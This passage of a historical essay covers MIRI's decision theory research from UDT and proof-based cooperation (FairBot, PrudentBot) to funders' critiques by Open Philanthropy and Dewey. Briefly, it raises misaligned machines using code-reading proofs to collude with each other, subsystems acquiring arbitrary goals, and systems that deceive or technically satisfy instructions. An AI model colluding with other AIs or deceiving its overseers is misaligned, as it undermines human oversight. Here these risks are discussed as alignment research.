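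Yudkowsky granted much of this in 2018. He thought the first powerful AI should carry out a limited task that would stop anyone else's unaligned AI from destroying the world soon afterwards. He thought a CDT agent might plausibly be adequate for that if it thought only about a narrow range of things, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, but he didn't think people should attempt those with their first AI.

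This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can align a superintelligence without a better decision theory, at least if people can use a restricted machine first. Yudkowsky still thought that its builders should understand the better theory, because they could use it to work out which restrictions a CDT machine needed. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting method. He would trust a programmer who understood a complicated method but chose a simple one because it was easier to debug, and would have less faith in one who chose the simple method because it was the best she could understand. His argument supports studying decision theory as a margin of safety, which is close to the milder claim in the body of the companion paper.

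In another discussion, one of Cohen's critics thought the loss could be far bigger than any blackmail payment. He believed that most of the value people could create might come from cooperating with distant agents they can never affect or hear from, with each side acting on its predictions about the other. A CDT machine would never cooperate this way, and neither would its successors, because they too would ignore any correlation that began before the rewrite. Cohen answered that nothing anyone does can affect such distant places. This is the same disagreement as the one about playing against a copy, so the example won't persuade anyone who still accepts CDT.

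### What the programmers can do

The machine in Retro Blackmail can't fix its problem because its original code already exists. Its programmers can prevent the problem because everything a blackmailer later learns from the code depends on what they write. Even a programmer who accepted CDT would therefore choose to write a machine that refuses the blackmailer. Someone who could predict the programmers could exploit them in the same way, but nobody has a programmer's source code to base such a prediction on.

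Paul Christiano made a similar point in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, part of which *Christiano decision theory excerpt* reproduces. He said that causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that uses CDT, because doing so has bad consequences. He also said philosophers hadn't thought much about what an AI should use, but he doubted they could defend CDT as the answer if pressed.

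If he is right, Soares and Fallenstein have identified a job that programmers can do but the machine can't. Cohen proposed running an aligned CDT agent and letting it design its own replacement, since by definition it will pick the program with the best effects. He accepted that the agent would be vulnerable until then. But in Retro Blackmail, the replacement is still vulnerable.

Christiano's point also means that programmers don't have to settle the philosophers' dispute about Newcomb's problem first, because both sides would want a machine that refuses. They still need to tell the machine whom to refuse and when. An exception for one researcher and one virus is easy to write, but covering cases nobody has thought of would take a general rule, and nobody had a satisfactory one.

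### Asking what people would have wanted

If no satisfactory theory existed, or nobody found one in time, Soares and Fallenstein's fallback was to have the machine work out which theory humans would have wanted. They call this approach "indirectly normative" and took the idea from Bostrom.

This kind of delegation differs from the kind that fails in Retro Blackmail because the machine is not supposed to use its own judgement about which theory is best. A CDT machine that looks for the decision theory that would serve it best will arrive at son of CDT. If it instead tries to work out which theory people would choose after long reflection, it might arrive at a different one.

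Soares and Fallenstein doubted that people knew enough decision theory to trust the machine with even that one decision. Their examples do little to support this doubt. CDT goes wrong when others act on predictions of what the agent will do, but predictions about the machine don't change what humans would have wanted. So using CDT doesn't seem to prevent the machine from working out what they would have wanted.

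The harder part is defining what it means for people to have thought about a question long enough and well enough. In 2012, Yudkowsky objected to any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its builders couldn't answer. He thought such questions were hard because nobody knew which procedure would give the right answer, not because they needed more computation than a human mind can manage. People who knew the right procedure, he argued, could probably work out the answer themselves.

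Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, took nearly the opposite view, that ideally an AI would solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy. He worried less about it settling on CDT than about it doing the philosophy badly and making a subtler mistake. For example, it might spend too long simulating an opponent in a negotiation, giving the opponent a reason to commit to a harder bargain. Dai has since discussed with Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, whether people must solve "metaphilosophy" (what philosophy is and how to do it well) before trusting AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

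The machine might also have to hurry. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, consequentialist agents have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as possible, which amounts to making many commitments at once. Because no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, each must decide how long to think before committing. It may have to give in to commitments others have already made if it thinks too long, or bind itself to something foolish if it commits too early. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues, more hopefully, that an aligned superintelligence would deal with the problem for people. This would require it to have time to think before anyone threatens it.

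A more cautious version of delegation came up in a later online discussion. One participant thought that decision theories were more like values than like beliefs about the world, since agents that start with CDT and agents that start with EDT modify themselves into different things. He suggested building AIs that avoid actions based on decision theories that humans might reject on reflection, and that help humans think the question through. This resembles corrigibility, the agenda's term for machines not resisting correction. Such a machine wouldn't need the right decision theory as long as it could recognise when its choice depended on a disputed one. Another participant strongly disagreed with the comparison to values. He expected more intelligent agents to cooperate reliably with copies of themselves, though he granted that they would not all end up with the same theory.

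Soares and Fallenstein also argue that even if CDT were good enough to start with, people would still have to study decision theory, though the focus of the research might shift. CDT isn't fully specified, so anyone building a machine to approximate it and look for something better later would have to work out the details. Besides the old difficulty of locating the machine's action among its transistors, the designer would have to allow for transistors that break or overheat, and specify which policies are available to the machine and what counts as an observation.

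Anyone who plans to write a decision theory into a machine therefore has a good reason to study the subject. An engineer who gets a capable machine some other way can make it work without answering these questions, but she won't know what it is optimizing for.

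## 2014 to 2015: the proposed repair and where it stopped

Soares and Fallenstein argued that CDT and EDT were inadequate and described a partial repair. Their case for the research needed one, because they had promised in the agenda to cover only problems on which people could make progress immediately. If every attempt at a better theory had failed, a sceptic could have agreed that the problem was real and still funded other work.

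The proposed repair was updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It makes two changes to CDT. The agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action, and it treats its choice as determining what its algorithm does wherever it runs. Choosing a policy is enough to handle Counterfactual Blackmail, but Retro Blackmail needs both changes.

### Choosing a policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything the agent might observe. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the machine has a decision to make only if it gets the message that the virus is out, so it has two possible policies, either paying or refusing when the message comes.

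Under CDT, the machine picks the best action given what it has already seen. Under policy selection, it chooses the policy that would have the best results overall, then follows it in whatever situation it is in. Since the researcher releases the virus only if she foresees payment, the best policy is to refuse, and a machine that somehow received the message would still refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why the machine would disregard the virus already being out, though doing so seems perverse. The researcher decides by working out what the machine would do if it saw the message, so in a sense the machine acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the message or is only part of her prediction. They add that an agent loses nothing by choosing policies, because its policy can be to react to each observation separately if that is best.

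This argument judges a policy by how it does across all the situations the agent might have ended up in. The man in Schwarz's example, who can escape ruin by paying $1, would answer that he is in only one of them.

The philosopher David Gauthier had already advocated policy selection in 1994, and Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. A causal decision theorist can also accept a version of policy selection, since a CDT agent would modify itself to use roughly that version to stop its optimization target from drifting.

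That causal version still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats whatever the researcher learns from the original code as fixed.

### Choosing for every copy

Dai also changed what it means to suppose that an agent chose differently. In CDT, one changes the physical output of the agent's hardware and leaves alone everything the hardware doesn't affect, while in UDT one changes the output of the agent's algorithm, and so changes what happens everywhere the algorithm runs. Yudkowsky had used the same idea in his example of calculators on Mars and Venus, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at it independently.

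An agent that uses UDT therefore cooperates with a copy of itself, even though it gives no weight to the other player's payoff. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher's analysis of the old code also reflects the algorithm's output, so the machine refuses to pay.

This kind of supposition, a logical counterfactual, is a problem because it is about something impossible. If a fixed program outputs "cooperate", that is a mathematical fact, and supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 7 is even. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that some of them seem to make sense. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If P equalled NP, much of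 the encryption on the internet would fail, and this claim would seem just as sensible after someone had proved that P ≠ NP. In standard logic, however, anything follows from a falsehood, so logic gives no reason to prefer the conclusion that encryption would fail to its opposite.

In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein shortened the companion paper for an AI conference in Berlin and changed its justification. They left out the blackmail cases, and where they had written that causal reasoning sometimes fails "in dangerous ways", they now wrote "in counter-intuitive ways". The abstract still contains the word "necessary", but the word applies to studying counterpossibles in order to develop a decision theory that suits agents embedded in their environments. That is a reason to think the question is real, whether or not the answer would make any machine safer.

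### Drawing the graph

Their first attempt to make UDT precise adapts Pearl's causal graphs. The graph has a node for the agent's action and another for its algorithm, with arrows from the algorithm to every place where it runs. In the game against a copy, arrows lead from the algorithm to both players' moves, and from the moves to the payoff. For each policy, the agent sets the algorithm's node to that policy and recomputes everything downstream to find the expected utility. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

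Given the graph, UDT is as mechanical as CDT, but nobody could say how to get the graph. An accurate model of the world describes molecules without marking any of them as an algorithm. CDT already has trouble finding the agent's action among its transistors. UDT also has to separate the algorithm from the machine that runs it, then find everything else in the world that runs the same algorithm. An opponent might run it in another programming language or in deliberately obfuscated code. The graph should still show one algorithm, even if the two programs' text has nothing in common.

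Finding every exact copy wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A person who knows this can easily draw a graph in which the opponent's move depends on the agent's algorithm and a random element. But a record of past games can't show whether an opponent's moves depend on the agent's, as we saw with the opponent who matches 90% of the time. The right answer depends on which graph is correct, and UDT doesn't provide a way to tell.

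The other obstacle is working out what else changes when the agent's output changes. A program that copies the agent 80% of the time refers to the agent, so it clearly changes too, but the effect on a rival that consults a rough model of how such machines behave is much less clear. People can often answer causal questions by changing one thing and watching another, but nobody can change what a fixed program outputs and watch what happens to the rest of mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of how one logical fact can "affect" another, but they didn't have one.

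This gap remained after the 2015 paper. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, which also has an agent suppose that its algorithm gives a different output. Schwarz noted in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they didn't explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under that supposition, and that they listed this as the theory's main open question.

### Searching for proofs

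Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt doesn't use the graph. It treats the environment as a program, E(), which contains the agent's program, A(), and produces an outcome when it runs. One can then ask what can be proved about E() by assuming that A() outputs a given policy. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs by coding them as numbers.

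Proof-based UDT takes the code of both programs, a list of policies, and a list of outcomes from best to worst. It then works as follows:

1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. Go through the policies in order. For each one, ask whether arithmetic proves "if A() outputs this policy, then E() outputs this outcome".
3. Return the first policy that has such a proof.
4. If no policy has one, move to the next-best outcome and go back to step 2.
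5. If the outcomes run out, return the policy that comes first in alphabetical order.

In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0 if no virus comes, −100 if it comes and the machine pays, and −150 if it comes and the machine refuses. The policies are Pay and Refuse. In this simplified version, the machine gets no chance to edit itself. The search starts with the outcome 0.

- Suppose A() outputs Pay. The researcher, analysing the old code, finds that it pays, so she releases the virus. The machine doesn't get 0, and there is no proof that it does.
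- Suppose A() outputs Refuse. She finds that it refuses, so she releases nothing and the machine loses nothing. There is a proof of this, so the algorithm returns Refuse.

The algorithm never has to consider −100 or −150. Nobody had to tell it that the researcher had a copy of its code, or where to find that copy. If her copy were in a different programming language, the proof would have to show that the two programs give the same output, but the search would find any such proof that exists. The algorithm cooperates with a copy of itself by the same procedure, because it finds no proof that either move earns 3 and then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2.

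The best evidence in the companion paper that people could make progress is a definition a few lines long. It gives the answer Soares and Fallenstein wanted in a problem where CDT fails, as does every theory a CDT agent would switch to.

The definition is also seriously limited because it assumes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. It needs one because no computer can check whether a proof exists among infinitely many. Soares and Fallenstein thought this was acceptable because they were defining the best policy, not writing practical software.

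The need for certainty is a more serious problem. If an outcome depends on a coin toss, no policy provably leads to any particular outcome. If the researcher is wrong one time in a hundred, at random, there is no proof that refusing costs nothing or that paying costs $100 million. The algorithm goes through the whole list without finding a proof, reaches step 5 and returns Pay, because P comes before R in the alphabet. The search can also fail if the axioms are too weak to settle what other agents will do, which may well happen when those agents are searching for proofs about UDT.

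### Proofs from a contradiction

The definition can fail even without chance or other agents. Suppose a program always outputs Low when the available policies are High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. We use proof-based UDT to find the best policy for that program, and it happens to check Med before High.

Arithmetic proves that the program outputs Low, and therefore that it does not output Med. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. So there is a valid proof of "if the program outputs Med, then the outcome is 3", and UDT returns Med, whose actual outcome is 2. Such a proof is spurious because it relies only on the fact that the program does not output Med. In the companion paper, Soares and Fallenstein say only that UDT "may" make this mistake. In the conference paper, they add the condition about search order. Had UDT checked High first, it would have given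 the right answer, but it would still have accepted spurious proofs as well as real ones.

EDT has no answer for an action that the agent certainly won't take, whereas proof-based UDT can prove any answer it likes.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in a 2014 MIRI report that UDT escapes the problem when the program it analyses is UDT itself. Suppose arithmetic could prove that UDT won't return Med. Then it could also prove "if UDT returns Med, the outcome is 3", so UDT would stop at outcome 3 and return either Med or a policy it had checked earlier. It can't return Med, because arithmetic would then have proved something false. So it returns the earlier policy, which provably leads to 3, and the outcome really is 3. Therefore, either UDT gets the best outcome on the list, or no such proof exists and every proof it finds is genuine.

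A 2011 version of the algorithm handled the problem with an explicit rule called playing chicken with the universe. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. As a result, axioms that prove only truths can't prove that the agent won't take an action. In simple enough environments, an agent that always does as well as possible provably has to follow some rule like this. But that proof doesn't extend to environments containing other agents with the same powers, where blackmail and bargaining happen.

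Soares and Fallenstein found UDT's difficulty with other programs "troubling", even though self-analysis might seem to be all a machine needs to choose well. They had good reason to, since they wanted a procedure that would identify the best action for any agent. A real AI could at most approximate UDT, because nobody can build a halting oracle, so Benson-Tilsen's argument wouldn't cover it. An engineer who asked what would be best for that AI would be asking about a program other than UDT, just like someone asking about the program that always outputs Low. A related difficulty, the five-and-ten problem, appears in MIRI's 2018 work.

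UDT might handle chance by using probabilities instead of proofs, calculating expected utility given that A() outputs a certain policy. But if A() is deterministic, every policy except one has probability zero, which brings back the trouble with EDT. Avoiding this would require specifying which laws of logic fail if a program outputs something it doesn't in fact output, and what else changes as a result. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of logical uncertainty might help, but no satisfactory one existed. They admitted it was "not clear that these questions are meaningful", or that there was a satisfactory method to find. They were still optimistic that research could lead to significant progress. The agenda's test of tractability required only such progress, which is much less than an engineer would need if she couldn't trust a machine without the finished theory.

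### Losing to a weaker player

Soares and Fallenstein also gave an example, the $10 game, in which UDT reasons without error and still does badly. The person writes 9 because she expects the machine to predict it, and the machine writes 1.

UDT would do better only if her number depended on its policy, and in the story it doesn't. She has only heard that the machine is good at predicting people and hasn't analysed its code. Once she is certain to write 9, $1 is the most anyone could get from her.

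*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post, relates this to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A player can beat a perfect predictor by resolving not to swerve. In the discussion of the post, one participant said that a rock on the accelerator would do equally well. Another explained that being predictable amounts to making a binding commitment, because it convinces the opponent that certain options are gone.

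The post also includes a smaller game, with numbers from 0 to 3, in which the weaker player asks for either $1 or $2. If she asks for $1, she is sure to get it. If she asks for $2, she gets it when the other player predicts this and gives way, and otherwise she gets nothing. Asking for $2 is therefore better if the other player predicts her correctly more than half the time, so it can work even against a very rough predictor.

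Somebody in the discussion asked why the machine shouldn't rewrite itself to write 9 every time. That would help if the other person found out in time and wrote 1, but if they had already settled on 9, both would get nothing.

The philosopher Gary Drescher described the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor has already done. Whatever it finds, it then gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A predictor with less computing power may still be able to prove that the agent will reason this way, in which case she leaves box B empty. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes two formal versions in which one player has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. Proof-based UDT takes one box in one version and both boxes in the other. So even a precisely defined UDT didn't always win at Newcomb's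 problem, which had started the subject.

### Programs that read each other's code

The agenda's other sign of progress was *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studied programs that read each other's code before playing a single round. Game theorists already knew of a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting something else. But it is so fragile that adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes. Having each program simulate the other doesn't work either, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

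Barasz and colleagues instead studied a program they called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When FairBot plays itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, but Löb's theorem implies that it cooperates. To see why, let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

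1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does. So arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of P, then P".
2. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves P.
3. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem stops an agent from approving its successor on general grounds, but it makes two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who also devised the $10 game, was the first to prove this. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Arithmetic proves that if A has a proof then B is true, and that if B has a proof then A is true. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each, so arithmetic proves that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't require the programs to be the same, so two FairBots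 cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this proof using Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there only if Peano arithmetic doesn't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof by itself.

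| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Both cooperate | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates |
| DefectBot | Both defect | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

For programs of this kind, proofs establish how one program's move depends on another's, even if the two look nothing alike, something nobody could do with the graph. This is good evidence that some questions about logical dependence have definite answers, but it gives less reason to expect a complete theory. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which one of these programs could be the best and ran into several obstacles. One is that an opponent might cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot. With the payoffs used before, FairBot would get 2 against this opponent and PrudentBot only 1.

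Limited computing power seems to be less of an obstacle. Barasz and colleagues say that FairBot still cooperates with itself when it searches only proofs up to a large enough maximum length, and the 2016 paper works out a version of Löb's theorem for such agents. The idea remains in use, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation with itself in an appendix.

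FairBot and PrudentBot are only a few lines long, though, so other programs can easily prove things about them. For the method to work between real systems, each would need to see the other's code and prove from it what the other will do. A large program that learned its behaviour from data is unlikely to allow such proofs unless somebody designs it to. Two misaligned machines could also use the method to cooperate with each other, which people might not welcome.

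## 2015 to 2017: funders and other safety researchers question the case

FairBot and proof-based UDT were evidence that people could make progress on the problems MIRI had chosen. Donors also wanted to know whether solving those problems would make people safer. Open Philanthropy made the most thorough attempt to find out. Its staff had been talking to MIRI for years and already regarded advanced AI as an outstanding cause to fund, but MIRI did not convince them.

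### Five results, none of them on decision theory

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results MIRI considered its most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar, was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. None was about decision theory, so the reviewers assessed the part of the agenda that includes decision theory, but not MIRI's decision theory work.

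At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured papers by newer MIRI staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. It also wanted to avoid papers that Paul Christiano had co-written, because he was by then one of its technical advisers.

Two of the four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about 100 more hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

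The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. Some thought solving them would be helpful but difficult. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data.

The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy's staff, summarizing their advisers' view, compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They published the reviews of the three finished papers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

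MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews are weak evidence about progress, but a donor also had little to go on except trust in the researchers. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded. He later said he had wasted a lot of time by overestimating how many concepts he and Open Philanthropy's staff shared.

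Open Philanthropy could have closed much of MIRI's funding gap with $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It recommended $500,000 instead, and its staff said they could have made a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. They gave several reasons for paying anything:

- They might be wrong about the research. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers.
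- Few other people worked full-time on the problem, and MIRI's approach was unlike anyone else's.
- MIRI had been writing about the difficulty of giving machines the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was.

They expected to renew the grant after a year, but said they probably wouldn't keep renewing it for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

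### Logical induction and a larger grant

The stronger case came partly from the result on logical uncertainty, which the outside reviewers hadn't seen. A person who can't calculate the trillion-trillionth digit of pi would sensibly say there is a 10% chance it is a 7, and MIRI's researchers wanted a general account of why.

Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, came up with an algorithm that treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. The prices must be set so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

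If the algorithm kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for distant digits, a trader could sell shares forever at an average profit of 40 cents each, because as far as anyone can tell, about one in ten of those digits is a 7. The condition rules this out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents unless someone finds a pattern. Many other sensible habits of reasoning follow from the same condition.

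In 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In October 2016 he said that logical induction was serious progress on two of them, maybe three. Another problem on his list was identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein had hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help with that. Logical induction supplies the probabilities but leaves the problem of logical counterfactuals open.

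In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than planned, granting MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field since 2016, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

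On balance, the advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but the case that it had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable had become more robust. That is a reason to fund an unusual project, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the project is necessary. The new review was mainly evidence that MIRI's researchers could do excellent mathematics. It had less bearing on whether aligning a machine depends on this kind of mathematics, and still less on decision theory. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, and its staff said the basic pros and cons looked much as they had before.

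### A second agenda

Meanwhile, MIRI had assigned half its team to the agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in case the first powerful systems came from machine learning. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to align systems that work roughly as today's learning systems do but are far more capable.

Some of its eight topics concern the goals a machine learns. One is building systems that detect when their training data don't settle a question. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with the parable of a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They wanted a system that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification. Other topics concern limiting the damage from slightly wrong goals, by building systems that avoid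 large side effects or stop once they have achieved a goal well enough.

None of the eight topics in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016) is decision theory. Taylor and colleagues describe highly reliable agent design as a "separate research program" and call the 2014 agenda valuable, but they don't treat it as a prerequisite for their own problems. They still want very strong guarantees, for example that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. So MIRI was asking for the same confidence as in 2014 while exploring an approach that didn't require settling Newcomb's problem first.

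Open Philanthropy's staff saw the second agenda as a chance for MIRI to improve, though there was too little work for them to review. They also worried that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, and named Jessica Taylor, who led the programme, as the exception. Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, one of her three co-authors on the agenda, left MIRI in 2017, and the programme lost momentum. In 2018, MIRI's main public statement of its research returned to the topics of the 2014 agenda.

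### Dewey's objection

Earlier in 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. He said that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for it, but that most of the results neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture what MIRI believed. The version he found most compelling was close to the 2014 agenda's general case for theory, but it was based more on the risk of design mistakes than on the limits of testing. According to this argument, designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

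Dewey thought this argument's strength came from "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody can list in advance but that someone with a deep understanding might avoid. The argument doesn't involve blackmail, copies or predictors.

He agreed that CDT was an unsatisfying description of how an AI should decide, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they understood what it was doing well enough to be confident it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that understanding.

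Dewey's main evidence was the record of theories like the ones MIRI wanted. AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers every computable theory of its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It makes its predictions using Solomonoff induction. Dewey called theories like these complete axiomatic descriptions, and he had found no case of anyone using one to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided such a problem. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker claim than MIRI's.

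He suggested two possible reasons for this. A neural network that learns to predict its next input can be described as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction, but even if that description is correct, it may not help explain how the network works or predict when it will fail. The theory might also require so much computation that any practical approximation loses the properties that made the theory attractive.

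Dewey also noted that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers, although some of MIRI's other topics, such as corrigibility, had attracted several. A lack of advocates can reflect poor communication, and Dewey gave MIRI's decision theory as an example. After talking with a few philosophers who had studied it, he was fairly sure it was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he knew of no comparable group of informed outsiders who admired HRAD as a whole.

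He estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% after allowing for that other research. He thought 10% was enough to justify supporting some of the work, particularly since few others would fund it, and he judged MIRI's size at the time about right.

### If good reasoning is messy

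Much of the gap between 20% and 10% came from an alternative that Christiano was developing. He proposed training machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, rather than writing down principles of good reasoning. A person might spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI could then spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor to do that one quickly, and so on. Dewey liked this approach because it fitted existing AI research and did not require anyone to find and formalise every critical problem of reasoning in advance. People who don't know the right decision theory still have rules of thumb for uncertain cases, and a machine could learn those too.

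Christiano and MIRI disagreed partly about the nature of good reasoning. MIRI's researchers suspected that it had a fairly simple core, which theorists could discover as Shannon had discovered the ideal chess player. Christiano wanted methods that would work on "messy" systems, such as those produced by gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. If such a system's abilities come from many learned habits, a clean theory of decision may describe none of them.

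After discussing it with Soares and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, Taylor tried to explain why MIRI feared the messy route. She distinguished reasoning at the top level, which a system's designers understand, from reasoning inside subsystems, which they don't. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, understood its tree search and training method but not how the trained network judged a move. MIRI feared that the first AI able to change the course of history would be good at planning, that its planning would take place in a subsystem, and that the subsystem would have acquired a more or less arbitrary goal. If researchers understood good planning, they could build it into the top level, where they could see it.

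Soares made one correction, saying he didn't think anyone had to understand good reasoning to build a very capable system. If he did, he would be less worried "by a decent margin", because the people who built the dangerous machine would already have the knowledge to align it. He thought understanding would let people build systems whose planning is transparent. The 2014 agenda had claimed that flawed methods of causal reasoning are good enough for building a system but not for aligning it, and Soares's argument extends that claim to reasoning in general.

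Taylor also admitted that even if theory was the right way to find the core of good planning, nobody had cleanly argued that studying MIRI's particular topics, such as decision theory, was how to look for it. She thought the choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

Wei Dai objected that Christiano's approach might look promising only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano partly agreed, but replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise and that MIRI would face many of the same problems. Logical inductors, for example, can fail in unfamiliar situations much as neural networks can. He therefore wanted to work on the problems both approaches share before turning to decision theory or self-reference. He gave his own approach roughly even odds of working, and believed that MIRI thought it obviously wouldn't. The two sides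 never settled the matter. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview by AI Impacts, still describes the disagreements as "messy" and imprecise.

### Soares's reply to Dewey

Soares called Dewey's summary decent but didn't think every minor flaw would be catastrophic. He thought designers could make early decisions that seemed small but later made the system extremely difficult to align. He compared these to a choice the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. Attackers still exploit the programming mistakes that result from this choice. The comparison is a good argument for care with early decisions but a weaker one for abstract theory, since programmers learned how much this choice mattered largely from experience.

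He also described a different kind of failure from the one MIRI had stressed in 2014, in which a system passes every test and then fails. He thought that if a careful team's project went wrong, the team would most likely have failed to build general AI at all, or would see plainly that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. In the second case the team would already know it had a problem, so the reason to do theory early would be that theory takes a long time.

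Soares put less weight than Dewey on unknown unknowns, and said that MIRI often concentrated on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee. Dewey asked which of these failures a given HRAD topic would address. Soares answered that there was usually no simple match between a topic and a failure, and that he expected the topics to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures at once. His example was counterfactual reasoning, the central problem of MIRI's decision theory. He expected that a better understanding of it would help people understand the first general AI systems, and so make them more likely to build systems that avoid deception, unstable goals and extreme solutions that technically satisfy an instruction.

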